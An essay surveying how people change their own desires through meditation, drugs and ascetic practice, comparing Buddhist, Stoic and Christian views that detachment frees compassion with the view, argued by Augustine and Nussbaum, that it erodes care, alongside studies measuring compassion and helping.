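# Human self-modification of desire through meditation, drugs and ascetic practice, and its effect on concern for others

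## What it means to change one's own desires, and how concern for others is measured

Self-modification of desire means deliberately acting on oneself to change what one wants, rather than resisting a desire that remains. People have attempted it through meditation, drugs and ascetic practice. The French-American cardiologist Olivier Ameisen, who was dependent on alcohol and drank about 750 ml of Scotch on a typical day, attempted it with baclofen, a muscle relaxant that neurologists use to treat spasticity. Ameisen (2005) reported in *Complete and Prolonged Suppression of Symptoms and Consequences of Alcohol-Dependence* that he had managed long periods of abstinence, but craved alcohol throughout them and needed daily planning and constant attention to stay sober. In January 2004 he began prescribing himself high doses of baclofen, raising the dose every third day. After five weeks, at 270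 mg a day, the craving stopped. When he wrote up the case, he was in his ninth month without symptoms, on less than half that dose.

Ameisen's report on himself cannot show that baclofen works for others. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes a double-blind trial with 80 alcoholics that found no difference between baclofen and a placebo, though at a ninth of Ameisen's peak dose. Agabio and Colombo (2014), in *GABAB receptor ligands for the treatment of alcohol use disorder*, note that studies of patients with severe alcohol dependence gave stronger evidence of an effect than studies that included moderate cases. Ameisen's case is instructive because he already knew how to go without drinking and wanted to stop wanting to drink. He was partly motivated by concern for other people. He had stopped seeing patients in 1997 because he was afraid that one of them would phone with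 chest pain while he was drunk and get careless advice.

So the desire he wanted to lose stood between him and his patients. What happens to concern for others is much less clear when people weaken or redirect their desires more broadly, or when a medicine or a brain implant does it for them. Craving may crowd out compassion, so that losing it leaves more room to care about others. Or caring about someone may itself be a kind of attachment that fades along with the rest. This question interests people who think about AI because future AI systems may be able to modify their own motivations, and only humans have a long record of attempting it. How far that record applies to machines is a separate question.

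### Desires about desires

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 argument is outlined in lecture notes from Pomona College. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as drink. The first-order desire that moves a person to act is that person's will. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand them, but does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug.

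Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug while wanting a different desire to prevail. The wanton addict has never considered which of his desires should prevail, and Frankfurt says the same of small children and all non-human animals. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, and a different desire could have moved him instead.

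By Frankfurt's test, Ameisen had the will he wanted while he was abstinent, because he acted on his desire to stay sober. But he also had a craving he wanted gone. Frankfurt's account focuses on which desire a person acts on, so it is less useful for distinguishing a sober man who craves from one who does not, which is the distinction that matters most for self-modification.

### Wanting, liking and learning

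Later experiments on rats have shown that desire, which Frankfurt treats as a single thing, has parts that can occur separately. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review this work, much of it their own, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Liking is the pleasure of a reward at the moment of getting it. Researchers infer it from facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human infants do. Wanting is attraction to a reward, or to a cue that predicts one, and it depends on the chemical messenger dopamine. When experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing anything of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as before when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats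 pursued food harder but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

People can even want something without noticing that they want it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users chose between a button that delivered saline and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

A person can want something without liking it, without wishing to want it, and apparently without knowing it, which complicates any claim to have changed one's desires. When a meditator says that a craving for alcohol has gone, this is good evidence of what they feel but weaker evidence of what they would do with a drink in front of them.

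Desires also differ in where they come from. An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or displeasure, such as an infant's response to sweetness. A learned desire is a particular want that a person acquires from such drives through experience, such as a desire for one brand of whisky or for a promotion. Learning can reverse the particular want without changing the drive. After aversion training, rats gaped at a sweet taste they had formerly liked, but could still show liking for a different one. Most of what people set out to change about themselves is learned in this sense. Only evidence can show whether a given practice weakens one learned desire, weakens many, or changes the underlying drives, and this difference directly affects whether care for others survives.

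### What the methods act on

Meditation works on attention and habit. Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, gave students a course of about twelve minutes a day in which they attended to the breath or the body, noticed when the mind wandered, and practised not judging their experience. The course did not mention kindness, which compassion meditation explicitly aims to cultivate. Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, describe a practice in which people silently repeat wishes such as "May you be free from suffering" for a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone with whom they are in conflict.

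Drugs act on brain chemistry and often affect more than the desire they are meant to change. Baclofen reduced the effort that rats and baboons would make for alcohol, but Agabio and Colombo report that it had much the same effect on their efforts for sweet solutions, food pellets and an orange drink. If people respond similarly, a drug taken to reduce one craving may reduce desire in general.

Ascetic practice restricts people through fasting, celibacy, poverty, silence and a timetable that leaves them few choices. In Robinson and Berridge's account, cues trigger wanting, so one way a monastery could change desire is by removing most of those cues. The same account gives reason to doubt that the change would last after a return to ordinary life. People who complete a detoxification programme often relapse months later, when they are back in the outside world.

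Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to act on its circuits, most often to treat a movement disorder such as Parkinson's disease. Any change in the patient's motives is normally a side effect, as are the compulsions that some Parkinson's medicines cause.

### Approval before, during and after

Endorsement is a person's approval of a change in their own desires. Ameisen had wanted his change for years and was glad when it came, so his case raises little difficulty. A hypothetical case is harder. A woman goes on a long retreat to stop worrying about money, a change she approves of in advance. By the sixth month she has also stopped worrying about her brother, who is ill, and she approves of that too, because it feels like peace. Then she goes home, her old attachments return, and she is appalled that she never called him.

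None of her verdicts is clearly the one to trust. Before the retreat, she did not know what the change would be like. During it she knew, but the practice may have altered the standard she judged by as well as the desires she was judging, which would make her a milder case of Frankfurt's willing addict. Afterwards she could compare both conditions, but by then her old attachments had returned.

The Pomona College notes end with the questions of whether it matters how a person's desires became consistent with one another, and why one should stop at second-order desires when there could be third- or fourth-order ones. On the philosopher Scanlon's reading, Frankfurt's later work answers that a person must identify wholeheartedly with some of these desires rather than others. That does not help much with the woman on retreat, who was wholehearted in month six. Satisfaction in the middle of a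 practice is therefore weak evidence that the change was good, and even weaker evidence that it was good for anyone else.

### Empathy, compassion and helping

Concern for others also has several parts. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) adopts a definition under which people have empathy when they feel something similar to what another person feels, because they saw or imagined that person's feeling, and know that it began with the other person. Without that knowledge, the response is only emotional contagion. If empathy grows so strong that the line between self and other blurs, it becomes empathic distress, and people in that state tend to withdraw. Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering, together with the wish to relieve that suffering, and does not require sharing the pain.

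Singer's group scanned the brain of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist, while he imagined neglected children in an orphanage. When he only shared the children's pain, activity rose in regions associated with pain, and he reported distress. Activity rose in regions associated with reward and affiliation when he switched to compassion, and he reported warmth and concern. One monk producing states on request is weak evidence, but novices later showed a similar pattern. Empathy training made them feel worse while watching videos of suffering, and compassion training then returned their negative feelings to the starting level and increased their positive feelings.

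*Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) defines prosocial behaviour as behaviour that benefits others and requires some sacrifice from the person acting. People may help out of compassion, to follow a rule or to look good, and they may also feel strong compassion without helping.

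Researchers express how closely two things go together as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they rise in step). In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, people who had an occasion for empathy were more likely to report helping if they also felt it (r = .34). By contrast, in *Do Empathic Individuals Behave More Prosocially?*, about forty people played for money, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others made fewer generous choices (r = −.40). The sample is small and the result may be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to treat feelings of concern as a measure of helpful behavior.

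### How researchers measure concern

*Ways of Knowing Compassion* (Mascaro, Florian and colleagues, 2020) points out that questionnaires are by far the most common measure in trials that aim to increase compassion. Respondents rate how well statements about helping and sympathy describe them. The method is cheap and covers feelings that observers can't see. However, answers tend to reflect what people believe about themselves, and most people would like to be kind. The problem is acute in meditation research, because a course that praises compassion gives people who complete it another reason to describe themselves as compassionate. Some researchers instead ask patients, colleagues or teachers to rate the participants, but these raters have their own biases.

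In games played for real money, generosity costs the player something. In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites a meta-analysis in which players gave away about 28 percent on average. Weng and colleagues added a bystander. One player divides 100 points with a recipient who has none, while a third player, who has 50 points, watches. The third player can then spend points to help the recipient, who gains two points for each one spent. In a companion game, the third player can spend points to punish the divider. Ten points are worth a dollar. Players are anonymous and never knowingly meet again, so they can't gain a reputation for generosity.

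Researchers disagree about what economic games measure. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that researchers have used the same game to stand for altruism, generosity and sensitivity to norms without settling on any of them, and that the games are better suited to testing hypotheses than to measuring a trait. Individual scores also change over time. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, cite correlations of .57 to .63 between the same people's choices six weeks apart, and .36 after about four months. These correlations are too low for the games to serve as a test of any one person's character. The noise is less of a problem in experiments that compare group averages, because it affects both groups, but it still makes a real effect harder to detect.

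The most lifelike measure is whether people help someone in a staged or real situation. Lim and colleagues had each participant take the last free chair in a waiting area. A minute later, a woman on crutches came down the corridor, wincing, and leaned against the wall, while two actors in the other chairs ignored her. The researchers recorded whether the participant gave up the seat within two minutes. Of the students who had meditated for three weeks, 37 percent did so, against 14 percent of the comparison group. The meditators were no better at reading emotions from faces and voices, so a greater ability to recognize distress does not explain the difference. Staging such scenes takes trained actors and a lot of time, and each participant provides only one yes-or-no result.

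These measures agree poorly. Binder and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found a correlation of only .27 between how helpful people said they were and how much they gave away in the Dictator Game, which means the two measures have about 7 percent of their variation in common. A finding by Böckler and colleagues is more troubling for research on self-modification. They followed 332 people, most of whom took up to nine months of mental training, and found no relation (r = −.02) between how much trainees' self-described kindness grew and how much their altruistic behaviour did. Someone who feels kinder after a retreat may be kinder, but the feeling is weak evidence of it.

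Any training study also needs a comparison group. The simplest is a waiting list, whose members do nothing until the study ends. They get no attention from instructors and have no reason to expect improvement, so these differences, rather than the meditation, may explain a difference in results. An active control group does another plausible activity instead. Lim and colleagues assigned theirs to brain-training games on the same schedule. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) addressed expectation directly by giving one group a placebo described as a hormone that enhances compassion.

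Researchers usually report the size of a difference between groups as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.2 means the average trained person scores higher than about 58 percent of untrained people, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect. Böckler and colleagues found a gain of about this size in altruistic behaviour after three months of training in care and compassion (0.20 against the starting level, 0.30 against people who had no training), and they caution that small samples easily exaggerate such effects. The waiting-room experiment had 56 participants. Ten of the 27 meditators stood up, and if only nine had, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

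## The view that less craving leaves more room for compassion

On the liberation view, craving and self-concern are the main obstacles to compassion, so people who weaken them will care more about others. Ameisen's case fits on a small scale, since drinking kept him from his patients. Buddhists have developed the view in the most detail. The Stoics and Evagrius, a Christian monk in the Egyptian desert, reached similar conclusions in different ways.

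### How craving arises and ends

In Buddhist texts, craving (taṇhā) is one step in a causal sequence. A person sees, hears or thinks of something, and the contact produces a pleasant, painful or neutral feeling. Craving follows as an urge to get more of the feeling or to be rid of it. According to *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of the Thai monk P. A. Payutto's doctrinal handbook *Buddhadhamma*, this happens automatically. People crave sense pleasures and the continuation and importance of the self, and when things go badly enough they crave the self's destruction.

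On this view, a person who craves something also feels like its owner, with a supply to protect. Other people then look like threats, obstacles or competitors. Because this selfishness is part of the same reaction as the craving, anything that stops the craving should reduce the selfishness too.

A person can interrupt the sequence between feeling and craving by reflecting on what a thing is, what it depends on and what it is good for. One of Payutto's examples is eating. People who eat for the taste eat too much when the food is delicious and too little when it is bland. People who consider what food is for can still enjoy the taste, but they eat about as much as they need. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they could not feel are a difficulty for this account, because if some wanting arises without conscious feeling, people who watch their feelings will not catch all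 of it.

Buddhism distinguishes craving from another kind of desire, the wholesome wish to act (chanda), which aims at the good condition of the thing itself. Critics often ask why anyone without desire would do anything at all, and the Buddhist answer is that a person without craving can still act from chanda. In an example from Buddhadhamma, Sarah sweeps the floor because she wants it clean, while Harry sweeps because his mother has promised him sweets. Harry would happily skip the sweeping if he could get the sweets some other way, and his mother may have to supervise him. Similarly, someone who helps in order to be thanked, or to stop feeling bad, has a reason to look for an easier way to get the same result, unlike someone who wants the other person to be well.

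Buddhist texts use these terms less consistently than this suggests. In the Pali canon, chanda can mean any desire, and in one discourse the Buddha calls it the root of suffering. Later commentators separated wholesome desire from craving, and Payutto reserves chanda for the wholesome kind partly for convenience. He also says that people have to abandon craving, whereas the wish to act ends when they achieve its aim. The Buddha's attendant Ānanda makes this point by asking a brahmin whether he still wants to go to the monastery now that he has arrived. An arahant, a fully awakened person, has nothing left to achieve for themselves and so can act entirely for the benefit of others. Most people's motives are mixed. Parents may love a child whatever happens and still hope that the child's success will reflect well on them.

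### Goodwill and its imitations

Buddhists call the wish to act loving-kindness (mettā) when it is directed at living beings. It is the first of the four immeasurables, attitudes that a meditator tries to extend to all beings without limit. The fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa gives detailed instructions for developing them in the *Visuddhimagga* (Path of Purification), in the chapter available as edhamma's *The Divine Abidings*. Each attitude has a "far enemy", which is its opposite, and a "near enemy", which resembles it closely enough to be mistaken for it.

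| Attitude | What it involves | Far enemy | Near enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving-kindness (mettā) | Wishing others well | Ill will | Greed |
| Compassion (karuṇā) | Wishing to relieve others' suffering | Cruelty | Worldly grief |
| Gladness (muditā) | Taking pleasure in others' success | Aversion or boredom | Worldly joy |
| Equanimity (upekkhā) | Regarding all beings impartially | Greed and resentment | Ignorant indifference |

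Buddhaghosa compares loving-kindness, compassion, sympathetic joy and equanimity to a mother's attitudes to her four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to recover and the one in the prime of youth to enjoy it for a long time. She does not worry about the fourth, who is busy with his own affairs. Equanimity here is like her attitude to this last son, whom she cares about but does not need to help at the moment.

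Buddhaghosa calls grief the near enemy of compassion because both involve noticing that something has gone wrong. He means the grief of people who have lost, or failed to get, things they wanted, and he says that compassion fails when it produces sorrow. His distinction between compassion and grief resembles Singer's distinction between compassion and empathic distress.

Indifference is harder to detect. The woman on retreat who stopped worrying about her sick brother thought she had found peace, but Buddhaghosa would probably call it indifference, the "near enemy" of equanimity. Payutto suggests that people ask themselves whether they would still value someone who gave them no pleasure or security, but a person who has become indifferent may get the answer wrong. The distinction also lets defenders of the liberation view explain away any callous meditator by saying that he was only indifferent.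 To make the view testable, they need to explain how real equanimity shows in behaviour.

A meditator developing compassion starts with someone in obvious misery, moves on to a friend, a neutral person and an enemy, and continues until he no longer favours any of them, or himself. He then extends his compassion from one dwelling to two, then to a street, a village, a kingdom and eventually the whole world. Equanimity comes last in the training. Buddhaghosa says that nobody can develop it fully without deep concentration on the other three, just as nobody can put up rafters before building the frame. So a course that taught detachment without goodwill would omit most of what he thought made detachment safe.

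### Śāntideva's argument that no one owns suffering

Buddhaghosa trains people to be impartial, and Śāntideva seems to argue that they have no good reason to be partial. According to tradition, Śāntideva was an eighth-century monk at Nālandā, a monastic university in India. His *Bodhicaryāvatāra* is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who seek awakening for the benefit of all beings. In *The Śāntideva Passage*, Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) translate the central verses of chapter 8 and compare several ways of reading them.

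Śāntideva begins with the future. I protect my future body from pain even though that pain does not hurt me now. So I cannot ignore other people's pain on the grounds that it does not hurt me. Priest and colleagues reply that I have a causal connection with my future self that I do not have with strangers. If I drink too much tonight, I am the one who will have the hangover. In verses 101 to 103, Śāntideva tries to show that this connection does not matter. One way to set out the argument is this:

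1. A person is a series of moments and a collection of parts.
2. A series or a collection, such as a queue or an army, is not a real thing over and above its members.
3. So no one really exists who could own suffering.
4. If no suffering has an owner, the fact that I call some of it mine does not make it different from the rest.
5. Everyone agrees that suffering is worth preventing.
6. So all suffering is worth preventing, and mine has no special claim.

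Śāntideva may not have written all of these verses. The oldest known version of the text lacks nearly all of the passage on ownerless suffering, which a later editor seems to have added. That version relies more on the idea that beings belong to one world, as a hand and a foot belong to one body. Scholars disagree about whether the passage is an argument or a meditation exercise for people who already want to be compassionate. Lele argues in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva’s Ethics* that Śāntideva's claims about reality are premises for his ethical conclusions. Priest and colleagues point out that the passage could be both, since Buddhists also meditate on arguments.

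The best-known objection comes from Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism. Harris (2011) sets it out and partly accepts it in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* Williams argues that people can be selfish as long as they can tell themselves apart from others, and everyday distinctions are enough for that. Śāntideva could rule this out only by denying that people exist even in the everyday sense, but then there would be nobody to feel or receive compassion, and the bodhisattva's project would fail. Love of All Wisdom's *two concepts of altruism* (2010) adds that Buddhaghosa also analysed the self into parts but did not use this to justify altruism.

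Another problem comes from Śāntideva's own Madhyamaka school, which holds that everything, including suffering, exists only conventionally, not ultimately. Priest and colleagues observe that if we can disregard the boundaries between people because they are merely conventional, we can disregard suffering for the same reason.

Defenders of the argument have answered Williams in different ways. Barbra Clayton compares the argument to one against discrimination. I can tell myself apart from Archibald, but I still need to show that the difference justifies treating us differently. Mark Siderits holds that pains are real and that persons are a useful fiction for preventing them. I am in the best position to look after my own gums, so it is efficient for me to take special care of my own future. But when I could prevent more suffering by helping someone else, I should do that instead. Wetlesen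 (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, objects that Williams considers only an individualistic idea of the person, and thinks that Śāntideva's bodhisattva regards other people as part of himself. Harris finds this hard to reconcile with verses that describe suffering as having no owner, rather than a larger one.

The more serious worry is that the same premises could justify caring about no one. Śāntideva says that we should prevent either all suffering or none, and rules out "none" because everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented. Harris replies that people may agree only because they think suffering happens to lasting persons. Most people also think it acceptable to favour themselves to some extent. Śāntideva uses the unreality of the self to discredit that opinion, but it could also discredit the opinion that suffering should be prevented. Harris imagines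 a world in which suffering occurs only as flashes unconnected with any other experience, and has no intuition that he ought to do anything about it. If Śāntideva answers that real suffering matters because it belongs to a connected stream of experience, then each person has a reason to put their own stream first, which would again justify moderate selfishness.

Derek Parfit reached a similar position from within British philosophy in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that a person's identity over time consists in more particular facts, such as the connections between earlier and later mental states, which can be described without mentioning a person. He was building on a question from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which Vaccha quotes: if the self is only a series of feelings, why should one part of the series care more about another part than about a different series? Parfit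 thought it defensible to conclude that we have no reason for special concern about our own future, but also that we do, because the mental connections still matter. Susan Wolf objected that nothing follows from his theory about whom we should care about. In a later chapter, Harris agrees that her objection also applies to Śāntideva, but thinks Śāntideva has a better answer than Parfit. Much of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* describes how unsatisfying ordinary life is, which gives people a reason to change how they live that does not rest on metaphysics alone.

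The argument therefore fails as a proof, because people who care about nobody can accept everything Śāntideva says about the self and still care about nobody. But it might change people who already care about suffering and who put themselves first largely because their own self seems special. Parfit said that his theory made him worry less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's lives. That is one philosopher's description of himself, but it shows the kind of effect to look for.

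### Stoic goodwill

The Stoics held a version of the liberation view without denying that the self exists. They thought passions such as fear, craving and distress were mistaken judgments that something outside our control is good or bad for us. A wise person would be free of them but would still have "good feelings" (eupatheiai), with joy replacing excited pleasure, caution replacing fear, and rational wishing replacing craving. Stoics counted goodwill and affection towards other people as forms of wishing. Distress has no good counterpart, so a wise person does not feel pity, which they regarded as distress at someone else's misfortune. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, insisted that such a person would still calmly give the shipwrecked man a hand and the exile shelter.

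Freedom from passion does not by itself explain why anyone would care about distant strangers. Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century CE, proposed an exercise for extending concern to them. He pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles. The smallest contains the person's own body, the next contains their parents, siblings, spouse and children, and larger circles contain other relatives, neighbours, fellow citizens and finally all of humanity. The task is to keep drawing people inwards, treating those in each circle more like those in the one before. He suggested starting by calling cousins brothers and calling uncles and aunts fathers and mothers. Like Buddhaghosa's meditator, Hierocles extends concern in stages, but he does not ask anyone to give up their belief in a self. If his method works, people can become much less partial while keeping that belief.

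### Love as the child of apatheia

Evagrius (about 345 to 399) developed his view independently of Buddhism but drew on Stoicism, from which he took the word apatheia, meaning freedom from passion. In his *Praktikos*, a hundred short chapters on the ascetic life included in the Guide to Evagrius Ponticus, he says monks have to fight the passions and the demons who stir them up. He prescribes hunger, hard work and solitude against burning desire, and psalms, patience and mercy against anger. He writes that love is the offspring of apatheia.

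Evagrius held that a soul has apatheia, or freedom from passion, when even the memory of things does not trouble it. A monk who has reached this state no longer practises patience, because he has nothing left to endure. Apatheia therefore differs from resisting temptation in the same way that Ameisen's months without craving alcohol differed from his years of careful abstinence. Evagrius also expected the resulting love to be useful to others. In a letter on the website Roman Letters, he tells his correspondents that they have gained divine love through freedom from passion, and asks them for teaching that will correct his habits. His contemporary Jerome complained that a man without passions would be either a stone or a god.

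The weak point in Evagrius's account is that his monks practise kindness before they are free of passion, since he prescribes mercy as a treatment for anger. Buddhaghosa's meditators also begin with goodwill, and Buddhistdoor reports Wetlesen's view that compassion is the beginning of the Buddhist path, not its result. If people who complete such training are kind, the reason may be that they practised kindness, and losing their craving may have contributed little.

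### What trained people should be like

In *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) use Śāntideva's account to predict that people who deeply understand that the self is impermanent should be less afraid of death, and especially of ceasing to exist. They should also be less attached to their own lives and readier to give things up for others. Tibetan monks' answers to a questionnaire did not support these predictions. Garfield and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa. Good philosophy can remove self-centredness learned from bad philosophy, but removing the innate kind takes years of meditation. On this reading, believing in no-self should do little to change people who have not practised meditation.

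More specific predictions follow from the rest of the view. Trained people should change most in how they treat strangers and enemies, since attachment already leads most people to look after their families. They should be less upset by others' suffering and more likely to do something about it. They should also help when the work is dull and nobody will thank them, as Sarah sweeps without being promised sweets. And if the loss of craving is what frees compassion, then among people who do the same kindness exercises, those whose craving weakens most should become the most helpful.

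The view allows that some ways of reducing desire may not make people kinder. A drug that weakened all wanting might weaken the wish to help along with the craving. The best test would be to study people who have practised for years, whose training included goodwill, and whose craving has clearly declined. If they were calmer but no more helpful than before, defenders of the view could not easily blame too little practice or the wrong method.

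## The view that weakening desire also weakens care for others

If people who had practised for decades turned out to be calmer but no more helpful, defenders of the loss view would not be surprised. They think that caring about someone includes fearing for them and missing them, so people who train themselves out of fear and grief come to care less. One way to put the argument is this:

1. To care about someone is partly to be disposed to grieve if they die or come to serious harm.
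2. Thorough detachment removes that disposition.
3. So thorough detachment removes part of the care.

The conclusion is compatible with a good deal of kindness, since a person could lose the readiness to grieve and still wish others well and act on the wish. Defenders therefore have to add that losing this readiness matters, either in itself or because people without it help less. In her sixth month, the woman on retreat would probably have said that she wished her sick brother well, but she no longer felt the worry that used to make her phone him.

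### Epictetus on kissing a child

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism in the first and second centuries CE, tells students in *The Handbook* to start with small things. Someone who is fond of a pot should remind himself that it is a pot, so that he will not be upset when it breaks. Someone kissing his wife or child should remind himself that he is kissing a human being, so that he will not be upset when either dies. Epictetus compares a man with a family to a ship's passenger who goes ashore for water and picks up a shellfish on the way. The passenger may keep it, but he must drop it and run when the captain calls. A man whose child dies should say that he has given the child back.

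Modern admirers read Epictetus's reminder of death more gently. Robertson (2021), in *The Stoic Kiss of Death*, explains that the reminder is said silently and that Epictetus meant it as basic training. The translator A. A. Long, whom Daily Stoic quotes, points out that many children died young at the time, and reads the advice as a strong recommendation to care for loved ones while we have them. In another discourse, Epictetus asks what stops anyone from loving a person as someone who may go away, and says that Socrates loved his children this way.

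A parent who remembers that a child may die could well pay the child more attention while the child is alive, which is the period Long's reading concerns. The first premise, however, concerns how the parent would respond to the death. The advice is clear about that response, because its stated purpose is that the parent will not be disturbed.

Epictetus separates conduct from feeling even more sharply in his advice on visiting a mourner. The visitor should tell himself that the man is suffering because of his opinion about what happened, since the same event might not hurt someone else. He may speak sympathetically and even groan along with the mourner, as long as he does not "groan inwardly too".

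This is care in some ways, since the mourner gets company and perhaps more comfort than he would from a visitor who broke down. But the visitor thinks the mourner is mistaken about his loss and hides that opinion from him. In the History of Emotions Blog's *An interview with Martha Nussbaum on Neo-Stoicism* (2012), Nussbaum, an American philosopher, says that the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius compared this kind of comfort to an adult consoling a child who is upset over nothing. Adults care about a child who cries over a broken toy, but not about the toy. When a father mourns his son, the son is in the position of the toy, so the visitor may care sincerely about the father without minding the boy's death as the father does.

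Epictetus puts calm above another person's good when he tells a slave owner that it is better for his slave to turn out bad than for him to be unhappy. The editor Schweighäuser took this as advice not to punish a slave in anger, which would also spare the slave. Epictetus could also reply that nobody can make another person good. But the Stoics thought bad character was the only real harm, so a master who follows Epictetus's advice accepts the worst outcome for the slave in return for his own peace of mind.

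### Augustine and Aristotle on moderate passion

In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, the Christian bishop Augustine attacks the Stoic ideal and argues that people whose love is rightly placed will also fear and grieve rightly. He gives the examples of the apostle Paul, who felt continual sorrow for the Israelites, and Jesus, who wept over Lazarus even when he was about to raise him from the dead. Augustine also distinguishes two meanings of apatheia, the freedom from passion that Evagrius wanted for his monks. He considers freedom from emotions that are contrary to reason and disturb the mind desirable but unattainable in this life, and he considers having no emotions at all worse than any vice. He thinks that people can be quite free of pain in this world only by blunting their minds and bodies. He writes that those who pride themselves on being moved by nothing "rather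 lose all humanity than obtain true tranquility".

Augustine defended only some passions. He says that Christians are more concerned with why someone is angry or sad than with whether they are. This puts him close to Aristotle, whose followers, he reports, held that even a wise man has passions but keeps them within the limits set by reason. Someone who accepts this form of the loss view can be glad that Ameisen stopped craving alcohol, and will object only when a practice also weakens attachments to people.

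Moderation may be harder than this suggests. The Stoics thought that caring too much about things outside our control leads to grief, anger and jealousy, and eventually to cruelty. Nussbaum rejects their ideal but concedes much of this. First Things' *Eros and Rage* quotes her warning to Aristotelians that there is no safe way to combine "deep personal love with spotless moral purity". A fair comparison therefore has to weigh the harm attachment can do to other people against the harm detachment can do.

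Augustine also admits that he expects love and joy without fear or grief in the life to come, which seems to count against the first premise. If people in heaven love completely and never grieve, grief cannot be part of love. A defender can answer that the premise is about a disposition to grieve, which need never show itself, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. On this view, people in heaven would grieve if they lost one another, but they cannot lose one another. Epictetus's student, by contrast, has a child who can die, and he has trained himself not to grieve if that happens.

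### Nussbaum on what compassion presupposes

In her 2002 lecture *Compassion & terror*, Nussbaum explains why giving up grief might also mean giving up compassion. She thinks compassion contains three judgements: that another person is in serious trouble, that they do not fully deserve it, and that they are an important part of one's own life and goals. These goals need not be selfish, since people can value others for their own sake. Grief depends on a similar judgement of importance. So a Stoic who stops grieving by deciding that nothing outside his own mind matters must also stop feeling compassion, because other people's children and homes are outside their minds too.

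Nussbaum's main example is Seneca's letter on slavery. Seneca tells masters not to beat slaves or use them for sex, but he also asks whether being a slave harms a man whose soul is free. Nussbaum objects that if slavery does a person no harm, it is hard to see what harm a beating does, and Seneca no longer has his reason for forbidding beatings.

This objection applies to the Stoics' reason for being calm, but other calm people may have different reasons. Like the Stoics, Kant thought that human worth does not depend on luck, but he held that people need health and money to be happy, which gives others strong reasons to help them. Buddhists think suffering is bad enough to spend a lifetime trying to end it, so a Buddhist who no longer grieves can still judge that a sick man is in serious trouble. Nussbaum herself allows that we can imagine an invulnerable god who feels compassion for mortals,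 although she thinks people usually need a sense of shared vulnerability to grasp how serious another's trouble is.

Another of Nussbaum's objections does apply to Buddhists, because it is about motivation. Plato proposed an ideal city in which citizens would have no families of their own and would care equally about everyone. Aristotle replied that people care most about what they think of as their own and as the only one they have. No one in Plato's city would think of any child that way, so care would become "watery" and children would be neglected, like the work in a household with so many servants that nobody takes responsibility for it. Nussbaum sees the same danger in Marcus Aurelius, who practised thinking of good wine as grape juice and of sex as membranes rubbing together. She accepts that his exercises made him gentler towards enemies, but thinks they lead to a lonely "death within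 life" in which it is unclear why anything is worth doing.

Marcus is weak evidence for this view. He wrote these notes for himself and, as Nussbaum mentions, was leading a military campaign at the time, so he evidently kept doing what he thought was his duty. We can't tell from his notes whether he did it with less care for the people involved.

Nussbaum does not think ordinary attachment is enough either. In an example she takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, a humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed China, expresses his sorrow, and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger the next day. She also describes a baseball game in Chicago soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It began with a tribute to firefighters and cheers for the visiting New York team, and ended with part of the crowd chanting "U-S-A" at the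 umpire. She proposes keeping local attachments and educating people to extend their compassion. In effect, she agrees with defenders of the liberation view that attachment makes people partial, but disagrees with them about whether anything else would move people as strongly.

She also gives an example of someone who tried detachment and rejected it. Cicero, the Roman statesman, wrote a Stoic letter of consolation to a friend who had lost a child. Soon afterwards Cicero's own daughter died, and he was devastated. When his friend Atticus told him that such grief was unseemly, he answered that he could not go about his normal business and did not think he should. He regarded his grief as something he owed his daughter. If he was right, people who can no longer grieve have lost something valuable, even if they still help everybody around them.

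### Nietzsche's awkward support

In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887, translated 2014), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche asks why so many people have admired self-denial. He thinks that all knowledge comes from some perspective, and that we understand a thing more completely the more emotions we bring to it. Suspending all of them, even if we could, would be "castrating the intellect". If he is right, someone who has lost the capacity for grief no longer fully understands what a bereaved person has lost. This risk is plausible, although many people who train in detachment have grieved before and can presumably remember it.

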